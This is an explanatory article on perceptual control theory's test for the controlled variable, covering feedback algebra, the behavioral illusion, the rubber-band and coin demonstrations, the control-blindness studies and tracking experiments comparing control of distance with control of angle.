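# The test for the controlled variable as a way to find a system's goals

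## Behavior as the control of perception, and the test that follows from it

The test for the controlled variable is an experimental procedure for finding which quantity a person, animal or machine acts to keep near some value. It belongs to perceptual control theory, an account of behavior that William T. Powers (1926–2013), an American control engineer and independent scholar, developed from the 1950s onward. Powers held that organisms act to keep their perceptions close to values that arise inside them. A driver turns the wheel to keep the lane ahead looking right, and someone who feels cold puts on a coat, shuts a window or moves nearer the fire until the feeling goes. On this view, an experimenter can find a person's goal by disturbing a quantity and watching whether the person's actions cancel the disturbance and keep the quantity constant.

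In the theory, a "perception" is a signal inside the system that varies with some quantity, such as the temperature reading inside a thermostat. The term implies nothing about consciousness.

### Origins

Engineers worked out the mathematics of negative feedback in the 1930s. In a negative feedback system, a departure from a set value produces an action that reduces the departure, as when a thermostat turns on the furnace in a cold room. In the 1940s the cyberneticists, whose best-known text was the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), applied the idea to living things. Powers had worked closely with feedback devices during and after the Second World War. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, he read the cyberneticists and decided that he needed to apply their ideas differently. With two colleagues, Clark and McFarland, he published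 a two-part paper, "A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior", in 1960. His book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* followed in 1973, and he also made the argument in *Science* that year. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) gave the theory a general mathematical form and reported six experiments with people at a computer screen.

All these works opposed the idea that behavior is a response to stimuli. Behaviorists, who dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century, treated behavior as a chain that runs from an outside event, through the organism, to an action. *You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) argues that the cognitive psychologists who displaced them kept the chain and put mental processing in its middle. Experimenters of both schools change one thing in the surroundings, hold the rest constant and measure what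 the organism does. Powers objected that the chain is a loop, because an organism's actions change what it senses while it is still sensing and acting. In control terms, a sugary meal disturbs the blood glucose level that the body was already holding steady, although the meal looks like a stimulus to which the body responds by lowering its glucose, in an example from *The Psychologist*.

An older puzzle about purpose lay behind the dispute. In 1890 William James compared iron filings moving toward a magnet with Romeo moving toward Juliet, a comparison Marken retells in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. The filings stop against a card placed in front of the magnet, whereas Romeo finds a way past a wall. James saw that a purposeful creature keeps its end fixed and varies its path, but he could not explain how a future end causes present actions. Powers answered that the end already exists,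 as a signal inside the organism that specifies what it is to perceive. The present difference between that signal and the actual perception drives the action.

Powers thought that psychologists had missed this answer partly because of Wiener's diagram of a feedback system, in which an arrow marked "input" enters from outside. The arrow stands for the setting on the dial, and engineers draw it outside because a machine's users choose it. Readers trained to think about stimuli took it for a stimulus. Powers argued that nobody can adjust a living thing's setting from outside. An experimenter can only infer it from the state in which the organism keeps its perceptions.

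### The feedback loop

A driver keeps a car in the middle of its lane while the wind gusts from one side. The car's position in the lane is the controlled variable, the quantity that the driver's actions keep near some value despite influences that would change it. The driver's visual system turns light from the road into a perceptual signal that represents the position. The driver's nervous system also holds a reference value, which specifies what that signal should be and which the theory identifies with the goal. The error is the difference between the reference value and the perceptual signal. It drives the output, here movements of the steering wheel, which changes the car's position through the steering gear, the tires and the road, completing the loop. The wind also changes the position and is a disturbance, which is any influence on the controlled variable other than the system's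 own action.

The driver can correct for wind without feeling it or knowing how strong it is. When a gust shifts the car a little, the perceptual signal departs from the reference value, and the driver turns the wheel until the error is almost gone. The driver would correct for a sloping road or a soft tire in the same way, and might never learn which one was the cause.

A small piece of algebra shows how well this can go. Let p stand for the perceptual signal, r for the reference value, d for the disturbance and o for the output. Suppose that one unit of output and one unit of disturbance each change the variable by one unit, and that the perceptual signal simply equals the variable. Then

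p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

The equation for p describes the environment, where output and disturbance add up. The equation for o describes the system, which turns error into action. G is the loop gain, the product of all the amplifications around the loop. Both equations hold at the same time, so one can put the expression for o into the equation for p and solve:

p = [G/(1 + G)] r + [1/(1 + G)] d

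In *Perceptual Control Theory*, Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011) call this equation, with its remaining coefficients restored, the most important in the theory. As G grows, the coefficient of r approaches 1 and the coefficient of d approaches 0, so the perception comes to match the reference value whatever the disturbance. If r = 0, d = 10 and G = 99, p settles at 0.1 and o at −9.9. The disturbance would have moved the variable by 10 if the system had not acted, but it moves it by only a hundredth of that, because the output is almost the exact opposite of the disturbance. Two people can see this mirroring in their own hand movements with the rubber-band demonstration in Runkel's *Do it yourself* (2003).

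The arithmetic fails if the loop is treated as a sequence in which the driver looks, then steers, then looks again. If the example starts with p = 10, the system equation gives an output of −990. That puts p at −980, which calls for an output of 97,020, and so on without limit. Powers explained that this calculation leaves out time, whereas no muscle jumps instantly to its final position. He therefore let the output move only a fraction of the way toward its computed value at each step. With a fraction of one hundredth, the output reaches −9.9 in a single step. Any other positive fraction below two hundredths brings it to the same value more gradually, and a fraction above two hundredths makes it swing ever wider. A high gain therefore requires a slow response, and Marken describes the same trade-off in every control system that works properly.

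### The behavioral illusion

An observer who recorded only the disturbance and the output in the example would find that the output is always −0.99 times the disturbance. The observer would naturally interpret the disturbance as a stimulus, the output as a response, and −0.99 as a property of the organism.

To see why that reading fails, let the output reach the variable through a link of strength k, so that p = ko + d. In the car, k would express how far the car moves sideways for a given turn of the wheel. Solving as before gives

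o = G(r − d)/(1 + kG)

and when kG is large this is very nearly (r − d)/k. The gain G, which belongs to the organism, has dropped out. With r = 0, d = 10 and k = 1, doubling G from 99 to 198 changes the output only from −9.90 to −9.95. Leave the organism alone and halve k instead, and the output goes to −19.6. The observed link between disturbance and action therefore reflects the environment through which the action works far more than it reflects the organism. This is what Powers called the behavioral illusion. Marken's example is a cyclist who brakes for a pedestrian. On a wet road the same stop takes a different squeeze of the brake levers, and a bystander could suppose that the cyclist has become more responsive to pedestrians, when only the road has changed.

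Powers produced the illusion in the laboratory. Practiced subjects used a lever to keep a short bar of light level with the center of a screen, while a computer added a slowly varying random disturbance to the bar's position. In one version, the computer also made the link between lever and bar nonlinear, so that the lever had three times as much effect at the edges of the screen as at the center. Most subjects did not notice the change. They kept the bar as steady as before, to within about 2 percent of full scale, and the curve of lever position against disturbance was the inverse of the link that Powers had programmed. A psychologist who plotted that curve without knowing about the link would have attributed its shape to the subject.

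In these experiments, lever position and disturbance usually had a correlation stronger than −0.99, although the subjects could not see the disturbance. Lever position and bar position correlated at less than 0.1, although subjects could only tell where to move the lever by watching the bar. Someone using a standard analysis would conclude that the bar was irrelevant to the behavior. Marken recounts later giving people the same disturbance on two runs. Their lever movements were nearly the same both times, but the bar's movements were not. The subjects had canceled whatever the two runs had in common, so the bar movement that remained was mostly what differed between them.

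Actions are even harder to interpret because they depend on the system's goal as well as on the disturbance. If the reference value in the example rises from 0 to 5, the same disturbance of 10 produces an output of −4.95 instead of −9.9, and the variable settles at 5.05. In another of Powers's experiments, subjects had to keep the bar moving in a slow, regular rhythm despite the disturbance. The bar kept its rhythm, but the subjects' hands moved irregularly, so someone watching only the hands would have had little idea what the subjects were doing.

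The same algebra applies to an animal that works for food. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a lever delivers one pellet for every n presses. Suppose an animal keeps its intake at two pellets a minute. It will press 20 times a minute when a pellet requires 10 presses and 40 times when a pellet requires 20. Its intake is the same in both cases, though an observer may conclude that the leaner schedule has made it more eager. If one free pellet a minute is added to the dish, pressing at 10 presses per pellet falls to 10 a minute, and if two are added, it stops. Powers derived relations of this form from his equations and found them consistent with published observations. His paper reports no new animal data, and he acknowledged that on extreme schedules the effort of pressing would itself act as a disturbance.

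It is harder to say how much of psychology the illusion affects. The algebra requires a closed loop with high gain. Where an action has no effect on what the organism senses, k is zero, the output becomes G(r − d), and an experimenter who plots action against stimulus does learn something about the organism. Powers thought that this hardly ever happens. He reasoned that organisms notice small changes and their actions have large effects on what they notice, yet they do not oscillate wildly, so the feedback must be strong and negative. This argument is about organisms in general, and he granted that only detailed work on individual cases could settle the question. His own cases were all lever-and-screen tasks. Marken admits that tracking results of this kind have had little impact, perhaps because they seem irrelevant to other behavior, and he considers them strong evidence for closed loops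 but not proof.

### The steps of the test

If actions mostly mirror disturbances, the place to look for a goal is the quantity that the actions protect. A conventional experimenter looks for an effect of the surroundings on behavior. In the test for the controlled variable the experimenter looks for an effect that ought to be there and is missing. Powers described the procedure in his 1973 book, and later writers broke it into steps much like these:

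1. Propose a candidate variable, a quantity that the system might be keeping near some value and that its actions are able to affect.
2. Work out how far a given disturbance would move the candidate if nothing controlled it.
3. Apply the disturbance gently, in several amounts and directions. A push that overwhelms the system will look the same as an absence of control.
4. Measure how far the candidate actually moves and compare that with the prediction. If it moves the full distance, the system is not controlling it, and the search goes back to step 1.
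5. If it moves much less, find out what is canceling the disturbance, and check that the cause is the system's own action.
6. Find the means by which the system senses the candidate. A system cannot control what it cannot sense, so a candidate with no route to the senses has to go.
7. Block the system's perception of the candidate and disturb it again. Control should now fail. If the cancellation continues, the system is sensing the candidate by another route or controlling something else.
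8. Revise the candidate in the light of the misses and repeat, until every disturbance that ought to move it has little or no effect.

The experimenter tests one individual at a time. Group averages would not help, because two people in the same room may be controlling different variables.

Powers's fifth experiment shows the core of the procedure. The screen showed four bars side by side, each with its own random disturbance. The lever moved all four by equal amounts, the odd-numbered bars in one direction and the even-numbered bars in the other. Powers asked the subject to choose one bar and hold it steady. That bar stayed where the subject had put it and the other three wandered, although the subject could see and affect all four. Covering the steady bar with cardboard made it wander too, but covering any of the others made no difference.

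He then asked subjects to hold constant some other aspect of the display, without saying which. Most were baffled at first, and some stayed baffled unless he gave broad hints. Those who saw the possibilities could, for instance, keep bar 1 level with bar 4 while the pair drifted up and down together, or keep three bars in a straight line. Powers counted sixteen such static quantities, including the positions of the four single bars. A subject could control only one at a time because the lever moves in only one dimension. When a subject keeps bars 1 and 4 level, the position of either bar fails the test and the difference between them passes. The lever affects all sixteen quantities all the time, so the apparatus doesn't determine which one is controlled. The person chooses it, and an observer can use the test to identify that choice.

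Powers and colleagues offer a later version as a program that anyone can run. Three nearly unrelated disturbances move a red ball from side to side, change its shape from tall to squat, and rock it on its axis. The participant's mouse affects all three aspects at once, and the participant picks one to hold steady for a minute. The program then identifies the chosen aspect. They report that it is almost never wrong, though they give no error rate. The mouse movements correlate best with the two aspects the participant was ignoring, which is the behavioral illusion again.

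Once the test has identified a controlled variable, its reference value is easy to find because it is the value the variable holds when no disturbance is acting. Powers measured it at the start of every run, even when his instructions seemed to fix it, because subjects did not always set it where he intended.

### The stability factor

"Moves much less than predicted" needs a number. A common choice is the stability factor, which compares how much a variable fluctuates with how much it would have fluctuated without control. The measure of fluctuation is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

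stability factor = 1 − (observed variance ÷ expected variance)

In the worked example, with r = 0 and G = 99, p is one hundredth of d, so its variance is one ten-thousandth of the variance of d. If nothing controlled the variable, p would equal d and their variances would be equal. The stability factor is therefore 1 − 0.0001, or 0.9999. The table gives the corresponding values for other gains, with the disturbance again at 10. The row for a gain of 30 matters because Powers put the gain of most of his practiced subjects at 30 or more.

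| Loop gain G | Variable p | Output o | Stability factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | −9 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.32 | −9.68 | 0.999 |
| 99 | 0.1 | −9.9 | 0.9999 |

A system that cancels only half of each disturbance already has a factor of 0.75, so a value near that is weak evidence that the system is pursuing a goal vigorously. A negative value means that the variable fluctuated more than expected because the system's actions added to the disturbance.

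The expected variance depends on what the system is assumed to do when it isn't controlling the variable. In the calculation above, it does nothing. Powers assumed that it goes on acting without regard to the variable, so he added the variance of the lever's contribution to that of the disturbance. In the example this nearly doubles the expected variance and raises the factor to 0.99995, a trivial change here but a larger one when control is poor. He also used a different scale, on which 0 means no control and negative numbers mean control. The bar that a subject was controlling typically scored between −4 and −9. He estimated the odds against getting such scores without control at thousands to one up to billions to one. Bars that nobody was controlling scored anywhere from +1 to −1 in short runs and came close to 0 only in runs of about ten minutes, so a short record can make an uncontrolled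 variable look slightly controlled.

### Refuting and supporting a candidate

The two possible outcomes of the test are not equally conclusive. A system that is controlling the candidate variable will cancel most of any disturbance within its power. If the candidate moves by the full predicted amount, the system was not controlling it, and the experimenter can rule it out. This conclusion depends on the prediction being accurate, and it applies only to the time of the test, because people change what they control. A person who lets a bar drift now may have been holding it in place a minute earlier.

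Cancellation is weaker evidence, because it can occur even when the system isn't controlling the candidate. Passive systems also resist disturbance. A ball in a bowl rolls back when someone pushes it, which is why the test also checks what causes the cancellation and whether the system can sense the candidate. A harder problem is that a system that controls one quantity often stabilizes related ones too. In a lane of constant width, a driver who keeps the car a fixed distance from the left-hand line also keeps it a fixed distance from the right-hand line and from the center. All three distances therefore have the same stability factor when wind pushes the car. The test can distinguish them only where the lane widens, because there the driver can keep only one of the three constant.

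The experimenter therefore needs disturbances that would affect the rival candidates differently. Marken makes a related point against critics who say that an ordinary experiment would work just as well, such as warming a thermostat's sensor and watching the furnace cut back to show that the device controls temperature. He replies that a device that controlled humidity could show the same link between added heat and furnace output, so the link cannot identify the controlled variable. Marken allows only a tentative conclusion that the system controls a candidate variable, even after every disturbance the experimenter can think of has failed to move it.

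## The rubber-band and coin demonstrations

Powers's 1973 book also described two games that let people try the test without a laboratory. In both, one player keeps something constant, secretly or openly, while another disturbs it. The disturber can check any conclusion about the goal with the first player, who knows what it was.

### Keeping a knot over a dot

The first game needs two identical rubber bands, three or four inches long, and a sheet of paper with a dot on it. The players pass one band through the other and pull to knot the two together. Each player hooks a finger through a free end and stretches the bands about an inch above the paper. One player, the experimenter, moves her end in any horizontal direction, while the other, the controller, keeps the knot exactly over the dot. Runkel tells the experimenter to move slowly and smoothly, because nobody can cancel a movement faster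 than their reaction time allows. Most controllers need only a few minutes' practice.

The controlled variable is the position of the knot relative to the dot, and the disturbance is the pull of the experimenter's finger. Because the bands are identical, the controller can hold the knot still only by keeping his finger as far from the dot as hers, on the opposite side. When she pulls back, he pulls back, and when she circles to her left, he circles to his. An onlooker sees two hands mirroring each other and can't easily tell which is disturbing the knot. Even an onlooker who knows will probably fall for the behavioral illusion and say that the controller is responding to the experimenter's hand, because the knot hardly moves and so attracts little notice.

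That gives two candidates, the experimenter's hand and the knot, and hiding each in turn with a piece of cardboard can help decide between them. If the controller is following the hand, hiding it should disrupt his movements. If he is controlling the knot, hiding the hand should make no difference, while hiding the knot and dot should make his control much worse. Runkel reports that computer versions of the task give the second result. Some control may remain when the knot is hidden, because a controller who can still see the hand might aim for its mirror image.

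Gary Cziko, an educational psychologist, devised a clearer comparison, which appears in BluWiki's *Perceptual control theory/Demonstrations*, an online list of such games. The experimenter ties a string to her side of the bands. She holds her finger still and pulls the string with her other hand, and the controller moves, although the hand he seemed to be copying is motionless. Next she uses the string to hold the band in place and slides her loosened finger back and forth along it, and the controller's hand stays still.

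The other check compares how far the knot moves with and without control. The controller first holds his end still while the experimenter, starting with the bands nearly slack, pulls her end six inches straight away from the dot. The knot moves three inches, half as far as her hand. She then repeats the pull while he controls the knot, and it barely moves. If it strays a tenth of an inch when it would otherwise move three inches, and keeps to that proportion throughout a longer run, its variance is 1/900 of the variance expected without control, and the stability factor is about 0.999.

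The knot could also stay steady for a passive reason, as the ball in the bowl does. Powers pointed out in *Portable PCT Demonstrations* (Clark, Cziko and colleagues, 1993), a printed e-mail discussion among perceptual control theorists, that a nail driven through the knot into the mark would keep it there. Hiding the knot with cardboard tests for this, because a nail would hold the knot just as firmly when nobody could see it.

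A poor score can also mislead. Chuck Tucker, a sociologist who ran the task in classrooms, once asked volunteers to keep the knot anywhere inside a circle. He then deliberately moved his end so little that the knot stayed inside the circle even if the volunteer didn't move. Many in the audience thought the volunteer was confused or had made a mistake. An experimenter who tried only those small disturbances would see the knot move the full predicted distance and wrongly conclude that nobody was controlling it. Larger disturbances are needed to avoid this error, because a reference value can be a range.

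### One loop inside another

In a harder version, the controller moves the knot around the dot in a circle about an inch in radius, taking at least ten seconds for each turn, while the experimenter keeps disturbing it. The knot travels in a circle, but a pen held in the controller's loop leaves what Runkel calls "a random mess", because the hand has to cancel the disturbances as well as produce the circle. Powers's experiment with the rhythmically moving bar gave a similar result.

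This version also shows that the goal is a relationship between the knot and the dot, whose value the controller sets himself, rather than the dot. He can hold the knot an inch to the left of the dot as easily as over it, and if the experimenter slides the paper, the controller can move the knot along with it.

Runkel explains the circle with two control loops, one above the other. The lower loop keeps the knot at a specified position relative to the dot. The upper loop perceives the knot's motion and compares it with a reference value equivalent to one turn every ten seconds. The upper loop's output continually changes the lower loop's reference value instead of going directly to the muscles, and the lower loop cancels the disturbances. The same lower loop could serve a different upper loop, for instance if the controller decided to write his name with the knot.

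If the subject is moving the knot in a circle around the dot, an experimenter who tests the knot's position may find a reference value one inch to the right of the dot, and a few seconds later one inch below it. Both findings are correct, but each position is only a subgoal of the circling. To find the higher goal, she has to propose the circle as a candidate variable, then disturb the knot's position and check that the subject keeps it on the circle. Even then, the subject may be making the circle to achieve some further goal, such as pleasing the person who asked for it.

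Marken described an experiment in which the two levels briefly conflict. One person holds a hand in a fixed position and agrees to lower it on feeling a downward push. When pushed, the hand first presses upward and then goes down. According to Marken, the lower loop resists the push as a disturbance to the hand's position before the slower upper loop can treat it as a signal and change the reference value.

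Two people's control loops can also act on the same variable. Suppose the paper has two dots a quarter of an inch apart, and each player tries to hold the knot over a different one. Runkel predicts that a band will break, and the algebra of the feedback loop shows why. If both players have a loop gain of 99, and one unit of either player's output moves the knot one unit, the knot settles almost midway between the dots while the players each pull more than twelve inches in opposite directions. Only the strength of the rubber limits the force.

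While the bands hold, a third person who pushed the knot would find that it strongly resisted. The test would then give a single reference value, about an eighth of an inch from either dot, where neither player wants the knot. The third person would discover the mistake only by going on to check what was canceling the push and finding two players opposing each other.

### The coin game

The experimenter usually knows the goal in advance in the rubber-band task, but in the coin game she has to find it. The controller arranges four coins on a table to fit a pattern he has in mind, such as a straight line, and privately writes the pattern down. The experimenter then moves one or more coins. If the controller can still see his pattern, he says "no error". Otherwise he moves coins until he can see it again. They say nothing else, and even "no error" is optional, because leaving the coins alone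 conveys the same thing. Runkel notes that the procedure could therefore work with any sort of creature.

The game ends when the experimenter can make three different moves that she predicts the controller will correct and three that she predicts he won't. Someone guessing by coin toss would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. The two kinds of prediction also reveal different mistakes. If her candidate is too strict, she will expect corrections that don't come, and if it is too loose, she will see corrections she didn't expect.

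One of Powers's examples is the pattern "at least one right angle", which he thought might take a newcomer half an hour to find. Suppose the controller lays out four coins in a square. The experimenter guesses that he wants a square and stretches it into an oblong, but he says "no error". She then guesses that he wants a rectangle and pulls one corner outward, but the opposite corner is still a right angle, so he again says "no error". When she pushes the coins into a line, he moves one of them to make a right angle, without rebuilding the square. Each "no error" rules out a guess, and his correction shows her that one right angle is enough.

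A wrong candidate can survive all six moves if she chooses easy ones. If she had kept to "square", scattered the coins three times and slid the whole square across the table three times, she would have predicted every response correctly. She has to pick moves for which the remaining candidates imply different responses, as with the driver's three distances. Powers warned against becoming attached to a clever idea, and Runkel describes players who felt sure of a geometric pattern when the controller was keeping the coins in order of date, or in alphabetical order by name.

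A controller can also defeat the test by changing the pattern during the game. Powers suggested that the experimenter then look for a candidate one level above the arrangement of the coins. She could propose that the controller is changing the pattern whenever the experimenter gets close.

When the players compare notes, they may find that they wrote different things even though they agreed on every move. The experimenter may say "zigzag" where the controller wrote "N" or "Z". In another of Runkel's examples, the controller wrote "Large to small" and the experimenter saw a string of drops of water. Powers answered that the controller is trying to reproduce a perception, which the words only describe. The test identifies which arrangements the controller will accept and which he will correct. It can't distinguish between descriptions that divide the arrangements in the same way, so the observer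 has some choice in how to name a goal.

Two names that seem to describe the same pattern can still refer to different ones. A Z turned through a quarter circle looks like an N, but a zigzag remains a zigzag. If the experimenter turns the whole layout this way, a controller who wants an upright Z should turn it back, and one who wants any zigzag should say "no error". The players' agreement on six earlier moves does not settle which pattern is controlled until one of them tries this turn as the seventh.

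### What people infer from watching

People who demonstrated the rubber-band task had long noticed that audiences misunderstood it. In the 1993 discussion, Dag Forssell described putting a ping-pong ball over the knot to make it visible and showing the task to six people who knew nothing of the theory. They could suggest only that he was mirroring the other person. Cziko recalled a sharp control-systems engineer who gave up after a few minutes.

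In *Control blindness* (2017), Willett, Marken and colleagues turned these anecdotes into three studies. They made a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen in one end of a knotted band. The demonstrator, on the right, disturbed the knot, and the volunteer, on the left, kept it over a dot. The researchers told viewers that the demonstrator had given the volunteer an instruction and asked them what it was. They knew the instruction, so they could check the answers.

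| Study | Viewers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, university open days | about 100 | 0 |
| 2, online, first-time viewers | 203 | 26 (13%) |
| 3, told to watch the knot | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| 3, told to watch the volunteer's pen | 39 | 4 (10%) |

None of the viewers in the first study identified the volunteer's goal. The paper gives the number of participants as 102 in one place and 104 in another, but the result is the same either way. The volunteer's pen had left a trace that looked a little like two kangaroos boxing, and some viewers thought the volunteer had been told to draw kangaroos. Others guessed a horse, a map of Crete or the volunteer's own name. Many said that the volunteer was copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite. The researchers call this failure "control blindness", because the viewers saw the actions and missed what the actions kept constant.

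In the first two studies, viewers gave their answers, read the correct one, then watched the video again and rated how likely the correct answer was. In the online study, 68 percent of first-time viewers rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. The paper reports 75 percent for the open-day study, although the 87 people it counts would be nearer 85 percent. So most viewers could accept the goal once they had heard it. But no one saw a false explanation for comparison, so some of the high ratings may only reflect trust in the researchers.

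The third study tested whether people failed because they were looking in the wrong place. Willett and colleagues conclude that this wasn't the reason, because directing people to the knot produced almost no more correct answers than directing them to the pen. The evidence for this is thin. The knot group rated how much they watched the knot at only 4.78 on average, and the pen at 4.30, on a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 10 (all of the time). The groups were also small, and the knot group's instruction didn't mention the dot, without which a steady knot has no obvious meaning.

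The researchers also built a computer model of the volunteer, with one control loop for the knot's horizontal position and one for its vertical position. They measured the demonstrator's pen positions from the video frames and used them as the disturbance d. At each step, the model computed an output from the loop equations given earlier, with the knot's perceived position as p and the model's pen position as o, and moved its pen only a fraction s of the way toward that output. The model received no information about the shape of the pen's path and had no reference value for it. The researchers adjusted s, G and r in each direction until the model's pen matched the volunteer's as closely as possible.

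The two paths correlated at 0.98, and the typical difference between them was about 3 percent of the pen's range. The model's pen therefore drew the kangaroos too, as a by-product of keeping the knot in place. The model matched best with its reference position some way to the left of the dot. With the reference on the dot, the error rose to 7 percent. Willett and colleagues attribute the offset to parallax, saying that the volunteer viewed the board at an angle, so the knot looked centered when it was to one side. This explanation agrees with the theory's claim that people control what they perceive, but it came after the fact, since the researchers inferred the viewing angle's effect from the model's fit.

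The model shows that controlling the knot is enough to produce the volunteer's movements, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. At high gain the output is very nearly r − d, so a program that mirrored the demonstrator's pen around a suitable center would probably have fitted almost as well, and the researchers report no such comparison. The strong evidence for the volunteer's goal is the instruction, not the model.

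The same near-equivalence made the viewers' task harder. Someone told to "do the opposite" would have made almost the same movements as the volunteer, so only the small wanderings of the knot could tell a viewer which instruction was being followed. Viewers could not cover the knot, add a string or ask the demonstrator to try a different pull. The study shows that people who only watch do badly at naming a goal in this task, even when the goal is simple and the person pursues it successfully. It doesn't measure how often people go wrong elsewhere. Willett and colleagues cite two earlier tracking studies in which most viewers also chose wrongly from a fixed list of answers, but they acknowledge that their own result needs repeating in other settings. They also suggest that control blindness may hamper public policies meant to change behavior, which goes well beyond what their video study tested.

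The study also did not measure how well the test works, because none of the participants carried it out. A direct comparison would show some people the video, give others the demonstrator's end of the band, and count the correct answers in each group. Holding the band would probably not be enough without following the test's procedure. In Forssell's usual version of the game, the friend who has to explain Forssell's movements is the one disturbing the knot, and most friends still say that he is mirroring them. They move the band without proposing a candidate for the controlled variable and trying to rule it out.

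There are only informal reports of success for the test itself. Tucker wrote that he had rarely been wrong about what a volunteer was controlling, but he gave no count and had written the instructions himself. Powers's moving-ball program has a similar advantage, since there are only three aspects to choose from.

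## Whether a person tracking a target controls distance or angle

The moving-ball program's task is easy because the ball's position, shape and tilt vary almost independently. Other quantities vary together, as the driver's three distances do, so a person who controls one of them also steadies the rest. A person following a moving target with a cursor could be controlling any of several such quantities, and most tracking studies have simply assumed which one.

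### Area or perimeter

Marken's online demonstration *Control of Size* (2014) shows how similar two candidates for the controlled variable can look. The screen contains a filled circle and a rectangle whose height (h) keeps changing. For one minute, the participant moves a mouse sideways to change the rectangle's width (w), trying to keep the rectangle the same size as the circle. "Size" could mean area, w × h, or perimeter, 2(w + h). At the end, the program gives a stability factor for each.

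Suppose the rectangle starts at 10 by 10, with an area of 100 and a perimeter of 40, and its height grows to 12.5. Someone controlling area narrows it to 8, which makes the perimeter 41. Someone controlling perimeter narrows it to 7.5, which makes the area 93.75. The two movements are almost the same. If the height spends equal time at 8, 10 and 12.5, perfect control of the area gives a stability factor of 1 for area and 0.98 for perimeter.

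Larger changes in height make it easier to tell whether a person is controlling area or perimeter. With heights of 5, 10 and 20, a person controlling area needs widths of 20, 10 and 5, so the perimeter varies between 40 and 50 and its factor drops to 0.86. A person controlling perimeter would have to reduce the width to zero when the height reached 20. The program also plots width against height, which gives a curve for a person controlling area and a straight line for a person controlling perimeter. The plot also needs large disturbances, because the curve is hard to tell from the line over a small range of heights.

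The value at which the participant holds the rectangle is a further clue, though the program doesn't use it. A circle encloses more area than any rectangle with the same perimeter. If the circle's area is 100, such a rectangle can have an area of at most 78.5.

Marken finds perimeter hard to control, and he warns that poor control makes it hard to tell which candidate the participant is controlling. He advises researchers to define each candidate by a formula, because a word such as "size" covers several, and to look for the formula with the highest stability factor. This finds only the best of the formulas the researcher thought to test. If a participant were judging size by the rectangle's diagonal, the program would still report either area or perimeter as the controlled variable.

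### A cursor beside a target

In 2014 Marken applied the same reasoning to pursuit tracking, a task in which the participant tries to keep a cursor aligned with a moving target. The target was a purple oval that drifted up and down the screen at random. The cursor was a green oval some way to one side, and the participant moved it up and down with a mouse. The obvious candidate is the vertical distance between the two, which the participant would be keeping at zero. A second candidate is the tilt of an imaginary line joining them. If t and c are the heights of the target and the cursor, and s is the sideways separation between them, the candidates are

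distance = t − c

angle = arctan[(t − c)/s]

When the target moves, it disturbs both the distance and the angle, and both return to zero when the participant brings the cursor level with it. A high stability factor for one therefore comes with a high factor for the other. Only the formula for the angle includes the separation s, so changing s should matter to someone controlling the angle but not to someone controlling the distance. If the target is 10 pixels above the cursor, the line tilts by 5.7 degrees when s is 100 pixels and by 0.6 degrees when s is 980 pixels, while the distance is 10 pixels in both cases.

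The ordinary form of the test would now look for the participant's actions to cancel the effect of the separation s. The participant can't restore the separation, because the mouse moves the cursor only up and down. A change in s also leaves the angle at zero when the cursor is level with the target, but it changes the angle that a given vertical error produces, and so changes the loop gain. Marken therefore simulated one model that controlled distance and another that controlled angle, using the target movements that the participants had faced, and checked which model the separation affected in the same way as it affected the participants.

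If a feedback loop has a gain of 99 and the target is 100 pixels from the center of the screen, the cursor stops 1 pixel short of the target. Suppose both models have this gain when s is 200 pixels. When s is 800 pixels, the same miss produces about a quarter of the angle, so the angle model's gain falls to about 25 and its cursor stops almost 4 pixels short. In the distance model, the cursor stops 1 pixel short at both separations.

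After some practice, two participants, R.M. and M.T., each did ten one-minute trials in random order. They tracked a slow target and a fast one at each of five separations, from 0 to 980 pixels (20 centimeters). Marken scored each trial as the negative logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected variance in the target–cursor distance, so better tracking gave a higher score.

Both participants' scores fell as the separation grew. The angle model's scores also fell, while the distance model's hardly changed. Marken measured the agreement by R², the squared correlation between a model's scores and a participant's, which averaged .99 for the angle model and .51 for the distance model. Both figures overstate the agreement. The distance model's scores rose slightly as R.M.'s fell, but squaring the correlation hides its direction. The angle model's scores declined in the same pattern as the participants',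 but the model tracked much better than either person at every separation, and this difference doesn't lower the correlation.

Marken then tried to improve both models. People might judge vertical distance less finely when the target is farther off to the side, so he gave the distance model a threshold below which it registered no difference between target and cursor, and he raised the threshold as the separation grew. With four fitted thresholds, the distance model matched the participants' scores. The angle model did equally well once he added random noise of about 3 percent of the output range, an amount he considered realistic for the nervous system and kept the same at every separation.

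Two models can earn the same score with different movements, so Marken also compared each model's cursor with the participant's, moment by moment. The angle model's cursor matched the participant's more closely at every separation, especially the largest ones. As the separation grew, the participants' cursors wandered more widely around the target, and so did the angle model's. The threshold model's cursor stayed a constant distance from the target, and that distance increased with the separation. Marken reports that the difference in fit was statistically significant for both participants, with p-values below .011 and .025. Those figures are near what a one-sided test gives for his data, but the more common two-sided test gives about .03 for M.T. and .05 for R.M., which is borderline.

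### Doubts about the angle

Marken concludes that the distance hypothesis can be rejected. His results count against the two distance models he built, but a third would be much harder to rule out. When a miss is small compared with the separation, the angle is almost exactly the distance divided by the separation, so the angle model is nearly the same as a distance model whose gain falls as the separation grows. A person could be controlling distance and responding less strongly when the ovals are far apart, perhaps because the eyes cannot rest on both at once. Marken reports no such model, and it would have fitted about as well as his angle model. The angle model does have the advantage that its formula explains why the gain falls, while the distance model would need a separate explanation.

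The ordinary form of the test could distinguish control of distance from control of angle if the participant were given a different instruction. The experimenter could ask the participant to keep the cursor somewhat below the target, and slowly change the horizontal separation between them during the trial. To keep the line between them at a slope of 10 degrees, the participant would have to hold the cursor 35 pixels below the target when the separation is 200 pixels, and 71 pixels below when it is 400. Someone controlling distance would keep the cursor 35 pixels below throughout. Changing the separation would therefore disturb the angle, and the experimenter could check whether the participant uses the mouse to cancel the disturbance.

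The angle formula also fails at one of the separations Marken used, s = 0, because it requires dividing by zero. Any miss then makes the line vertical, so the angle doesn't depend on the size of the miss. Yet participants tracked best with the cursor and target in line, so they must have been using something else there, perhaps how far the ovals overlapped. Marken writes that the model used the "psychological value" of the separation, which is proportional to the real one, but that value is also zero when s is zero.

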